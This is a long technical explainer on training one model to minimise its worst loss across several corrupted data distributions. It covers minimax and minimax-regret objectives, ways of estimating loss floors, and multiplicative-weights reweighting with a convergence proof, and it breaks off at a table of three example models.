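# Training one model for the worst of several corrupted data distributions: minimax optimisation over several loss functions

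## One model for several corrupted versions of the data

Minimax training over several loss functions fits one machine-learning model to several data distributions. It measures a separate loss on each distribution and looks for the model whose largest loss is as small as possible, whereas ordinary training on the pooled data minimises the average loss. The choice between the two matters when the distributions are corrupted versions of one dataset and nobody knows which corruption will affect the data the model is used on.

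A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with intensities between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Some images are clean, while others have a checkerboard pattern behind the digit, are shrunk by 25% along both axes, or have noise that subtracts a random amount between 0.05 and 0.15 from every pixel. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) trained digit classifiers on these four kinds of image in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*. A *corruption* here is a known way of altering the inputs without changing the correct answer, as when a 7 is shrunk. Anyone with clean labelled images can therefore produce corrupted ones by applying the alteration, without labelling them again.

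Training four separate classifiers would require a way to pick the right one for each incoming image, and images aren't labelled by kind. A single model for all four kinds avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how much its errors on one kind count relative to its errors on another.

### Component, average and worst-case loss

A *data distribution* D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct answer. The model has adjustable parameters θ. A *loss function* ℓ(θ; x, y) is a non-negative number that is small when the model's output on x agrees well with y. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 when it is 0.1.

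The expected loss on D is the mean of ℓ over everything D can produce. No training program has access to that quantity. What it can compute is the *empirical risk*, the mean loss over a finite sample of n examples:

(1/n) · Σ_k ℓ(θ; x_k, y_k)

Most of machine learning consists of minimising this number. The definitions below use expected losses, but training uses the empirical risk on each dataset instead.

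Suppose there are m corruptions, counting "clean" as one of them, with distributions D_1, …, D_m. The *component loss* L_i(θ) is the model's expected loss on D_i. Two summaries of the m component losses compete:

average loss = (1/m) · Σ_i L_i(θ)

worst-case loss = max over i of L_i(θ)

Ordinary training on all the corrupted datasets, pooled with equal weights, minimises the average loss; this is the uniform-mixture baseline. The minimax problem is

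min over θ of max over i of L_i(θ)

and a model that solves it is a *minimax solution*.

Since the losses are non-negative, the worst-case loss is at least the average loss and at most m times the average. With four corruptions, an average of 0.1 could mean four losses of 0.1, or three losses of zero and one of 0.4. A bound on the maximum is therefore stronger than the same bound on the average. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) makes this point for losses on single training examples. It adds that if some model brings every loss to zero, that model minimises both objectives, which is also true for losses on whole datasets. The two objectives conflict only when lowering one component loss means raising another.

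### Why the maximum covers every mixture

In use, images will probably arrive as a mixture, perhaps 60% clean, 25% noisy and the rest shrunken or patterned. Let w_i be the share of corruption i. The weights w_1, …, w_m are non-negative and sum to one, and the set of all such weight vectors is the *simplex*. For three corruptions it is a triangle, and each corner puts the whole weight on one corruption. To draw an example from the mixture, first pick a corruption i with probability w_i and then draw a pair from D_i. The expected loss on the mixture is then

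Σ_i w_i · L_i(θ)

For a fixed model this is a linear function of the weights. It is also a weighted mean of the component losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. And it reaches the largest one at the corner where w_i = 1 for the corruption with the highest loss. Hence

max over w in the simplex of Σ_i w_i · L_i(θ) = max over i of L_i(θ)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues justify the same step in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by noting that a linear program has an optimum at a vertex.

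The equality means that a model with a worst-case loss of 0.4 has an expected loss of at most 0.4 under any proportions of the listed corruptions, so the designer does not need to know or estimate the proportions. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) built their method on this property in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. Federated learning trains one central model on data that stays on many separate devices, and they worried that the devices supplying the training data might not resemble the devices in use. In their example, a company's data comes mostly from expensive phones, 70% of which belong to technical users, but most phones in the target population belong to a group that is only 5% technical. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also treats the true distribution as an unknown mixture of the sources, with weights that can differ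 from each source's share of the samples.

Using dataset weights also helps computationally, because the weights can change gradually during training, whereas a maximum over m separate items jumps from one item to another.

The guarantee covers only mixtures of the component distributions. In a mixture of "noisy" and "shrunken", every image has undergone exactly one of the two corruptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover images that are both noisy and shrunken. If both can occur together, the combination needs its own distribution and its own component loss.

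### A worked example with two losses

Take a model with a single parameter θ between 0.5 and 1, and two component losses:

L₁(θ) = θ²

L₂(θ) = 3(1 − θ)²

As θ grows, the first loss rises and the second falls, so every improvement on one distribution costs something on the other.

The average loss is ½θ² + (3/2)(1 − θ)². Its derivative is θ − 3(1 − θ) = 4θ − 3, which is zero at θ = 0.75. The worst-case loss is the larger of L₁ and L₂. At θ = 0.5 this is L₂, which falls as θ increases until the two curves cross. Beyond the crossing, L₁ is larger and the worst-case loss rises. The minimax solution is therefore where θ² = 3(1 − θ)², which gives θ = √3/(1 + √3) ≈ 0.634.

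| θ | L₁ | L₂ | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.634 (minimax solution) | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| 0.75 (lowest average) | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Going from θ = 0.75 to the minimax solution raises the average loss by about 7% and lowers the worst-case loss by about 29%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of distributions in the data. If a share w of the data comes from the first distribution, the ordinary model (θ = 0.75) has an expected loss of 0.1875 + 0.375w, while the minimax solution has an expected loss of 0.402 for every w. The minimax solution is therefore better only when w exceeds about 0.57. At w = 0, the ordinary model's loss is less than half that of the minimax solution.

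The worst-case loss also has a kink where the two component losses cross, even though both are smooth. Its slope changes there from about −2.2 on the left to +1.3 on the right. Gradient-based training handles kinks poorly, which is one reason to restate the problem with a slack variable, an extra variable that must be at least as large as every component loss.

Equal losses at the minimax solution are not necessarily a sign of fairness, as a small example by Mohri and colleagues suggests. It has one input and two classes, and the answer is always class 1 under the first distribution and a coin flip under the second. Training on an even pool of the two gives class 1 a probability of ¾, with cross-entropy losses of 0.288 and 0.837. The minimax solution gives it ½, and both losses become 0.693. More data would not help the pooled model, since the calculation already assumes full knowledge of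 both distributions. The minimax solution lowers the worst-case loss by 17% but raises the average by 23%, because it gives up all predictive ability on the first distribution to reduce the loss on the second, which no model can predict. Something similar can happen with digits if the noise is strong enough to make some of them illegible.

### Adversarial training and robust statistics

Adversarial training also minimises a maximum, but it takes the maximum separately for each image, inside the expected value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, minimise the expected value of max over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), where δ is a small change to the input. An imagined attacker who knows the model picks the most damaging δ for each image. A corruption applies the same rule to every image and does not depend on the model. Suppose a classifier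 misreads three of ten images under noise and one different image under shrinkage. The average error is 20% and the worst-case error is 30%, but an attacker who can choose between noise and shrinkage for each image causes an error of 40%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) defines the average and the per-image measures for several types of attack, and regards the per-image measure as the natural one for security. That measure is needlessly severe for a camera that is simply out of focus.

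Robust statistics deals with training samples in which some points are themselves wrong. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from minimax training by timing. Minimax training prepares for the worst shift that could come after the model is final, whereas robust statistics corrects for earlier corruption and can therefore look for the most favourable clean-up of the sample. The two fields also treat high losses in opposite ways. In robust statistics, Huber's loss from 1964 equals ½t² for a small error t and grows only linearly beyond a threshold, so with a threshold of 1 an error of 10 gives a loss of 9.5 instead of 50. Worst-case formulations tend to emphasise the samples with large losses, as *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna, 2024) observes, and this does harm when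 the losses are high because the labels are wrong. In the experiments of *DORO* (2021), methods that concentrate on the highest-loss training examples gave poor and unstable results until the experimenters removed the outliers from the data.

### From Wald's decision rule to machine learning

The minimax criterion comes from statistics. In 1939 Abraham Wald proposed choosing the statistical procedure with the smallest maximum risk, where risk is expected loss and the maximum is over the possible states of the world. He developed the idea in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945) and in a 1950 book, which also explains the connection with two-person zero-sum games. How much he owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper on such games is disputed, according to Freeman's encyclopedia entry *Abraham Wald* (2008). In the digit problem, the corruption corresponds to the unknown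 state of the world and the model corresponds to the procedure.

Researchers in operations research studied similar problems in planning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces this work to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster dropped probabilities and looked for the decision that does best under the worst parameter value in a given set. Researchers neglected this approach, called *robust optimisation*, until the late 1990s. It was often too cautious because it considered only the worst value, so researchers turned to Scarf's kind of problem, now called *distributionally robust optimisation*, in which the goal is to minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set.

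The trained model depends heavily on which distributions are in the set. Since 2013, a common choice has been every distribution within some distance of the observed data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such a broad set can lead to training a model for distributions that would never occur. Mixtures of m known corruptions form a much smaller set, and the designer can inspect each corruption.

Some older learning methods minimised a maximum but were not described that way. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler count AdaBoost and the hard-margin support vector machine among them, with the maximum taken over single training examples. In statistics, *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) treated data from several groups, and the related paper *Magging* (2014) defines the target as the largest explained variance in the least favourable group. The idea spread through machine learning from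 about 2016. That year, Farnia and Tse's *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* derived prediction rules from the worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks and corrupted images in 2017. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues applied the same objective to predefined groups of the training data, which is known as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO).

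Theorists now often study the problem as *multi-distribution learning*, where the learner can also choose how many samples to draw from each distribution. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) describes most earlier algorithms as simulating a zero-sum game in which one player picks the model, or a blend of models, and the other picks the mixture of distributions.

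## Choosing the losses and making them comparable

Before training, someone has to list the distributions over which the maximum is taken. Listing the noisy digits twice doubles their influence on the average loss but leaves the worst-case loss unchanged. Adding a mixture of distributions already on the list also leaves the worst-case loss unchanged, because the mixture's loss can't exceed the largest of theirs. Redundant entries therefore only add computing time, but omitting a distribution or including one that can't occur can seriously harm the trained model.

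### Which distributions enter the maximum

A corruption that isn't on the list doesn't affect training, and only a test can show how the model handles it. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) advises engineers to deploy the model on a small scale first and look for patterns among the examples it handles worst. If the patterns reveal a group missing from the list, the engineers should add it and train again.

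An impossible corruption can hide a model's improvement on the other data. Suppose one version of the digits is so noisy that no image is legible. If all ten digits are equally common, the best a model can do on that version is to give each digit a probability of 1/10, for a cross-entropy loss of 2.303. The worst-case loss is then at least 2.303, however well the model classifies the other images. A model that classifies every clean digit perfectly can have the same worst-case loss as one that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 on every image, so the objective doesn't favour the first.

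Słowik and Bottou describe a milder case, in which one dataset comes from bad cameras. Its loss is always the highest, so minimising the maximum loss means training for that dataset alone. Small improvements on it then make performance on the other datasets much worse, so they would prefer to fix the cameras.

The severity of a corruption raises the same problem. For adversarial attacks, Słowik and Bottou point out that a tight limit on the changes excludes many that people wouldn't notice. A loose limit allows changes that would mislead people as well as the model, and these can dominate the maximum.

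### Rare examples and the case for the maximum

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give the main argument for accepting these risks. If 1% of the training examples are of a rare kind, a classifier with an average error of 1% may be wrong on every one of them. Their example is a face detector, which can learn from typical photographs that a face has an elliptical outline, eyes, a nose and a mouth. From a rare example, a watermelon with two eye-like marks, it can learn that the outline and the eyes aren't enough. Typical examples rule out most of the candidate classifiers, and a few rare ones can then be used to choose among the rest.

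Their theorem gives the number of rare examples this takes in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Let d be the VC dimension of the whole class and d′ that of the classifiers with an error of at most ε on typical examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the obvious estimate is that reaching an error of at most ε on rare examples takes d/ε of them. The theorem lowers this to d′/c when every classifier that does well on typical examples has an error on rare ones that is either at most ε or above c. In a simplified face detector with four features, c is 1/8. With ε = 0.01, the requirement drops from 100d to 8d′, and d′ may be much smaller than d.

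The argument holds only if some classifier in the class makes no errors and training finds one that also fits the rare examples. There must also be more rare examples than outliers. One proposed remedy for outliers is to train on a small random subsample, and in the worked case the guarantee requires about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested the idea on about 274,000 image crops of faces and non-faces, holding out a tenth for testing. Their method, which concentrates on the examples with high loss, reached a test error of 0.14% (roughly 38 mistakes) after 27 passes through the data. Ordinary training was still at 0.35% (roughly 96 mistakes) after 14,000 passes. But they had first discarded every crop that an earlier network of the same design misclassified, to make sure that a perfect classifier existed, which is the main condition of their argument. The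 experiment supports the argument under that condition, but it didn't cover data where some errors are unavoidable.

Data scarcity matters less with corruptions, because the designer can corrupt any clean image. The harder condition to meet is that one model can do well on every corrupted distribution.

### Why raw losses may not be comparable

For squared loss, the effect of noise is easy to separate out. Let h(x) be the model's prediction and h₀(x) the true mean of the answer y for input x. As Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, point out, the expected loss splits into two parts:

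E[(h(x) − y)²] = E[(h(x) − h₀(x))²] + E[variance of y given x]

The second part doesn't depend on the model, so training on a single distribution can ignore it. When there are several distributions, it can differ between them, and then it affects which loss is the largest.

The running example shows how much this can matter. Let θ now range from 0 to 1, so that each loss can reach its own minimum, and add 0.3 to the second loss to represent label noise:

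L₁(θ) = θ²

L₂(θ) = 3(1 − θ)² + 0.3

Setting the two equal gives θ² − 3θ + 1.65 = 0, so the minimax solution moves from 0.634 to about 0.725. Both losses are then 0.526. L₂ exceeds its lowest possible value, its *floor*, by only 0.226, while L₁ has risen by 0.124 because of noise that no model can remove. More noise pushes the solution further:

| Floor of L₂ | Minimax θ | L₁ = L₂ | L₂ above its floor |
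| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.634 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.526 | 0.226 |
| 0.6 | 0.829 | 0.688 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a floor of 1, the minimax solution is the best model for the second distribution. Training on the even pool would give θ = 0.75 in every row, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change where the average is lowest.

Losses can also differ in scale. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, encountered this problem when they trained speech recognisers on several languages at once. Their loss, the negative log probability of the correct transcript, tends to grow with the length of the recording. Many of the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognised best. Dividing the loss by the length did not solve the problem.

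Bartelds and colleagues say the ideal loss would adjust for length and count only the excess over each language's floor, but they found the floors too hard to estimate for speech. Instead, they compared batches of roughly equal total duration and used a softer rule for the weights so that no language could dominate training. This lowered the error on the worst language in all five sets of languages they tried, by up to 47.1%, and the average error by up to 32.9%. Losses on corrupted copies of the same digits are mostly on similar scales, but their floors can still differ.

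### Minimising the worst regret

If the floors cause the trouble, the obvious remedy is to subtract them. Write b_i for the lowest value of L_i that any model in the class can reach. The regret on distribution i is L_i(θ) − b_i, and the minimax regret problem is

min over θ of max over i of [L_i(θ) − b_i]

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed this objective in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* and used a small example to show how far it can differ from minimising the worst loss. The task is to predict a number under squared loss. Under the first distribution the number is always 0.1, and under the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

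| Prediction | Loss, always 0.1 | Loss, coin flip | Worst loss | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The coin flip adds 0.25 to the loss of any prediction. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3. Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, which has a loss 0.03 lower than 0.3 does on the coin flip and 0.21 higher on the noise-free distribution.

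In the extended running example, subtracting the floors of 0 and 0.3 gives back the original two losses, so the regret solution stays at θ ≈ 0.634. The regret there is 0.402 on both distributions, compared with a worst regret of 0.526 at θ = 0.725. The floors depend on both the data and the class of models. If θ had to be at least 0.5, the floor of L₁ would rise to 0.25 and the regret solution would move to about 0.709.

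For the coin-flip classifier of Mohri and colleagues, the regret solution gives class 1 a probability of 0.8, compared with ½ for the minimax solution. The regret solution's regret is 0.223 on both distributions.

A bound on the worst regret also holds for any mixture of the distributions. The lowest achievable loss on a mixture is at least the weighted mean of the lowest achievable losses on each distribution, so the regret on the mixture is at most the weighted mean of the separate regrets, and hence at most the largest of them.

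The regret solution isn't better on every distribution, though, and neither is the solution with the smallest worst loss. Agarwal and Zhang give a case with three models in which they consider the worst loss the better guide:

| Model | Loss on first distribution | Loss on second distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 |

The floors are 0 and 0.4. Model B has a worst regret of 0.5 and model C slightly more, so minimax regret selects B. But C is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second, and it has the smallest worst loss. B is selected because model A sets the floor for the first distribution, even though A is useless on the second. This can happen in practice when the best models for different distributions have little in common, possibly because they overfit.

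### Estimating the floors

The floors have to be estimated, most directly by training a separate model on each distribution and recording its loss. An error of at most e in each estimate raises the worst regret of the solution by at most 2e, but the direction of the error also matters. A poorly trained reference model makes the estimate too high, so avoidable errors are treated as noise. Measuring the loss on the reference model's own training data can make the estimate too low.

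Słowik and Bottou therefore evaluate the reference model on held-out data. When a distribution has few examples, they add data from the other distributions with a smaller weight, choosing the weight that works best on held-out data from that distribution.

Hastings and colleagues compared minimising the worst loss with minimising the worst regret on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to predict whether a person's hair is blond or dark, and the four groups combined hair colour with gender. To add noise, they replaced the labels of half the dark-haired people with random ones, blond or dark with equal probability, so about a quarter of the labels in those groups were wrong. Minimising the worst loss then gave a worst regret of 28.89 percentage points of accuracy, which occurred among blond men, whose labels had no added noise. Minimising the worst regret instead gave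 a worst regret of 10.00 points. With the original labels, both methods had a worst regret of 10.00 points.

The four extra training runs took 7 hours 28 minutes, on top of about 5 hours for the main run. Hastings and colleagues avoid them by training a second model, f, alongside the first. It looks for a predictable pattern in the errors y − h(x) by maximising

E[2(y − h(x))·f(x) − f(x)²]

Noise averages out for each input, so h₀(x) can replace y in this expression. Completing the square turns it into

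E[(h₀(x) − h(x))²] − E[(h₀(x) − h(x) − f(x))²]

If f can represent the difference between any two models in the class, the maximum over f equals the regret under squared loss, so the floor doesn't need to be estimated separately. Training took 7 hours 28 minutes. The method matched minimax regret on the noisy labels, with a worst regret of 10.00, but did worse on the original labels, at 13.33. Its average accuracy was also about three percentage points lower in both versions.

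*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang et al., 2023) keeps the floors, the lowest risk achievable on each distribution, but estimates them during training. Early errors in these estimates bias the updates, and the paper proves a bound on this bias for convex losses.

Faster computing doesn't remove the need for data. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies k distributions that share one best classifier but have some wrong labels. Checking that a classifier is within ε of the best requires distinguishing an error rate of, say, 25% from one of 25% + ε, which takes about 1/ε² samples from each distribution. For ε = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 samples, compared with 100 if the labels had no noise. The only way to avoid the 1/ε² requirement is to learn each distribution separately,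 which takes about d/ε samples for each, where d is again the VC dimension.

Aiming at each distribution's own unknown floor adds a further term of order k√d/ε. Aiming at a known noise level avoids this term, which is a practical reason to prefer a target known in advance.

### When minimising the worst loss is provably worse

The examples so far are small or use artificial noise. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, worked out how large the gap can get for a family of linear regression problems with several outputs. In these problems, the data in use may come from any distribution within a distance ε of the training distribution, where distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

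The best possible guarantee on regret is proportional to κε², where κ measures how sensitive the problem is to small shifts. Minimising the worst regret and ordinary regression with a penalty on the largest singular value of the coefficient matrix both achieve it. Minimising the worst loss can be worse by a factor of about √m, up to a constant, where m is the number of outputs, if κ is at least 2 and there are at least as many inputs as outputs. Noise is again the cause. In the examples used in the proof, the noisy outputs determine the smallest achievable worst loss, and reaching it forces one coefficient to be far too large.

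The gap disappears when there are only a few outputs, when the noise is concentrated in a few directions, or when the shift is small enough. In simulations with inputs and outputs totalling 20 to 400, the regret from minimising the worst loss grew roughly with the square root of that total, while the regret from the other two methods stayed level. These simulations follow the constructions in the proof, and Nietert and Kuhn warn that other problems may not show the same gap. Their set of distributions is also infinite, so the factor √m doesn't apply directly to a short list of corruptions.

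### Choosing between raw loss, regret and a preset target

Słowik and Bottou put all the options into one formula by subtracting a constant r_i from each loss:

min over θ of max over i of [L_i(θ) − r_i]

Equal constants give the raw worst-case problem, and r_i = b_i gives minimax regret. The constants can also be targets set for each distribution. Ordinary training fits the formula too. In the extended example, the even pool gives θ = 0.75, with losses of 0.5625 and 0.4875. If these losses are used as the constants, any other θ makes one loss exceed its constant, so 0.75 is the solution. Pooling the data therefore also implies an unstated judgement about which differences in loss are acceptable.

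A workable procedure, which builds on their recommendations, is as follows.

1. Train a separate model on each distribution and measure its loss on held-out data. If one of these losses is unacceptable, improve the data or the class of models first, or take the distribution off the list if it can't occur in use. No joint model can do better than the floor.
2. If the floors are nearly equal, use the raw losses. Subtracting the same constant from each of them wouldn't change the solution.
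3. If the floors differ, decide whether the total loss matters or only the avoidable part. In the extended example, θ = 0.725 keeps the expected loss at 0.526 under every mixture, while the regret solution can reach 0.702. Someone who has to keep the total down should stay with the raw loss, noise included. Someone who wants a model close to the best possible on every distribution should use regret.
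4. If there are outside requirements, or the floors are too hard to estimate, subtract a preset target for each distribution. With targets of 0.45 and 0.70 in the extended example, the solution is θ ≈ 0.649, and both losses are about 0.03 below their targets. If the largest difference is still positive at the solution, no model in the class can meet all the targets.
5. Compare the component losses of the finished model with those of the alternatives. If regret has given up a large gain on one distribution for a tiny one on another, as in the three-model example, replace the floor responsible with a target that a joint model could plausibly reach.

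## Solving the problem by reweighting the datasets in rounds

Given a set of corruptions and losses, the goal is to find a model whose largest loss is small. Ordinary training minimises an average loss, but the average can have any weights, and Chen and colleagues' method adjusts them. They train a model, raise the weights of the datasets whose corruptions it handles badly, train another model with the new weights, and repeat.

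### A game over the dataset weights

Chen and colleagues analyse the method as a zero-sum game. A trainer chooses a model θ to minimise the weighted loss Σ_i w_i · L_i(θ), and an opponent chooses the dataset weights w to maximise it. If the trainer chooses first, the opponent will put all the weight on the corruption with the highest loss. The trainer's best choice is then the minimax solution, whose worst-case loss is the *minimax value* τ. In the running example (L₁ = θ² and L₂ = 3(1 − θ)², with θ between 0.5 and 1), τ is about 0.402.

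Choosing second is much easier. The trainer then knows the weights, and the problem becomes ordinary training on a mixture of the datasets. The method only ever asks for this. It assumes a *training oracle*, an idealised training procedure that takes dataset weights w and returns a model θ with

Σ_i w_i · L_i(θ) ≤ α · min over θ′ of Σ_i w_i · L_i(θ′)

The oracle's approximation factor, α, is at least 1. An oracle with α = 1 is exact, and one with α = 1.2 returns models whose weighted loss is at most 20% above the lowest possible. Nobody has such a guarantee for neural networks in general, so Chen and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, achieves one for some α.

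The algorithm has five steps.

1. Give each of the m corruptions a weight of 1/m.
2. Call the oracle with the current weights and store the model it returns.
3. Measure all m component losses of that model and add each one to a running total S_i.
4. Make each new weight proportional to exp(η · S_i), and scale the weights so that they sum to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T models. For each prediction, draw one of them at random, each with probability 1/T.

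The positive number η is the step size. Adding L_i to the total has the same effect as multiplying the weight by exp(η · L_i), which is why the rule is called *multiplicative weights*. With η = 1, if one corruption's loss is 0.5 higher than another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 in that round.

The rule is much older than this use. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe how researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory discovered it independently. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used it for boosting, which turns a weak learner, an algorithm that barely beats guessing, into an accurate one. Their version puts the weights on single training examples and calls the weak learner in each round, so the method of Chen and colleagues has much the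 same structure, with whole datasets in place of examples. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) uses a similar game for corruptions that can differ from one input to the next, with a separate set of weights for each input.

### Three rounds on the running example

For weights w₁ and 1 − w₁, setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives the exact oracle's answer:

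θ = 3(1 − w₁)/(3 − 2w₁)

Equal weights give θ = 0.75 as before, with losses of 0.5625 and 0.1875. With η = 1, the new weights are proportional to e^0.5625 ≈ 1.755 and e^0.1875 ≈ 1.206, so w₁ rises to 1.755/2.961 ≈ 0.593. The next two rounds repeat the same steps.

| Round | w₁ | θ | L₁ | L₂ | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.673 | 0.453 | 0.320 | 0.399 |
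| 3 | 0.624 | 0.643 | 0.414 | 0.381 | 0.402 |

While L₁ exceeds L₂, w₁ keeps rising and θ keeps falling. The changes shrink to zero as the two losses become equal, at the minimax solution θ ≈ 0.634. A fourth round gives θ = 0.636.

With an exact oracle, the weighted loss in the last column is a lower bound on τ in every round, because no model can have a lower weighted loss with that round's weights, and the minimax solution's weighted loss is at most τ. After round 3, someone who didn't know τ could tell that it lies between 0.4018 and 0.4140, and that the third model is within about 0.012 of the best possible.

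The algorithm returns one of the three models at random, with expected losses of 0.477 and 0.296. This is worse than using the third model alone, because the draw can pick an early model. The early models' influence shrinks as 1/T, and after 50 rounds the worst expected loss is 0.406.

It matters that the weights change gradually. If the opponent instead put all the weight on whichever corruption had the larger total so far, every model after the first would be the best one for a single distribution, θ = 0.5 or θ = 1. Even the ideal random mix of those two models has a worst expected loss of 0.5.

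### Proof of the guarantee

For losses between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues prove the bound

max over i of (1/T) · Σ_t L_i(θ_t) ≤ α·τ + √(2 ln m / T)

where θ_t is the model from round t. The left-hand side is the worst expected loss of the randomised model, which uses each θ_t with probability 1/T. The proof goes through the weighted loss in each round,

a_t = Σ_i w_{t,i} · L_i(θ_t)

and shows that the trainer never pays much more than τ, while the opponent collects almost as much as it could have by betting on the worst corruption throughout.

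For the trainer's half, the component losses of the minimax solution are all at most τ, so their weighted mean is at most τ for any weights. The lowest achievable weighted loss is therefore also at most τ. The oracle comes within a factor of α of this minimum, so a_t ≤ α·τ in every round.

For the opponent's half, let Φ_t be the sum of exp(η · S_i) over all corruptions after t rounds. All totals start at zero, so Φ_0 = m. In round t, each term grows by a factor of exp(η · L_i(θ_t)). The dataset weights are each term's share of the sum, so the whole sum grows by the weighted mean of these factors:

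Φ_t = Φ_{t−1} · Σ_i w_{t,i} · exp(η · L_i(θ_t))

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, says that for losses between 0 and 1 this weighted mean is at most exp(η · a_t + η²/8). Multiplying over all T rounds gives

Φ_T ≤ m · exp(η · Σ_t a_t + T·η²/8)

Φ_T is also at least as large as any single one of its terms, exp(η · S_i). Take logarithms of both bounds and divide by ηT. For every corruption i,

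(1/T) · Σ_t L_i(θ_t) ≤ (1/T) · Σ_t a_t + ln m/(ηT) + η/8

The first term on the right is at most α·τ, by the trainer's half of the argument. With η = √(2 ln m / T), the other two terms add up to (5/8)·√(2 ln m / T), which is smaller than required.

Chen and colleagues use half this step size, for which the calculation gives a term about 6% larger than the one in their theorem. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln m / T), four times their step size, where the term is half of √(2 ln m / T).

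The method also works if we subtract a floor or target r_i from each loss. The subtracted sum, Σ_i w_i · r_i, doesn't depend on θ, so the oracle solves the same problem as before and only the totals change. But the factor α no longer carries over, because if most of the loss is noise, a model whose weighted loss is 20% above the lowest can have a weighted regret many times the lowest. The guarantee then requires an oracle whose error is at most a fixed amount, and the bound increases by that amount.

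### How many rounds it takes

For four corruptions and 50 rounds, the added term is √(2 ln 4 / 50) ≈ 0.235. It shrinks as 1/√T, so reducing it to 0.01 takes 2 ln 4 / 0.01² ≈ 27,700 rounds. Each round is a full training run, and the rounds must run in sequence because each depends on the losses from the one before. If training takes a day, 27,700 rounds take 76 years. The number of corruptions matters much less because the required number of rounds grows only with its logarithm, so 40 corruptions need about 2.7 times as many rounds as four.

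When some model does well on every corruption, far fewer rounds are enough. Convexity gives exp(η·x) ≤ 1 + (η + η²)·x for x between 0 and 1 and η up to 1. Using this in place of Hoeffding's lemma leads to another bound from Chen and colleagues:

worst expected loss ≤ α(1 + η)·τ + ln m/(ηT)

Take an exact oracle and τ = 0.01. With η = 0.5, about 555 rounds bring the excess over τ down to 0.01.

Arora and colleagues show that no rule for the weights could do better by more than a constant factor if the losses could be arbitrary. In their proof, one option always has a loss of ½, and each of the others has a loss of 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. No rule can predict the tosses, but by luck one option will usually finish ahead of the rule by an amount of order √(T ln m). In the training game the losses aren't arbitrary, because the trainer responds to the weights. The excess in the running example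 is about 0.227/T, which falls much faster than the bound.

More rounds do not reduce α. If τ is 0.3 and the oracle's models are 50% worse than the best, the guarantee never goes below 0.45.

The assumption that losses lie between 0 and 1 is also restrictive, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the losses can reach B, dividing them by B makes the theorem apply, but the added term is then B times as large. With B = 10, four corruptions and 50 rounds, the term is 2.35, about the loss from guessing uniformly among ten digits. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method on neural networks, but it gives little indication of how well 50 rounds will work.

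According to *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (2018), the algorithm requires too much computation for real applications, even if a near-optimal oracle exists. This objection led to methods that update the model and the weights together in one training run.

### Why the output is a randomised model

The proof bounds each loss averaged over the T models and says nothing about any one of them. In the running example the last model was fine by itself, but this isn't always so. Suppose only three models are available:

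| Model | Loss on clean digits | Loss on noisy digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean specialist | 0 | 1 |
| Noise specialist | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 |

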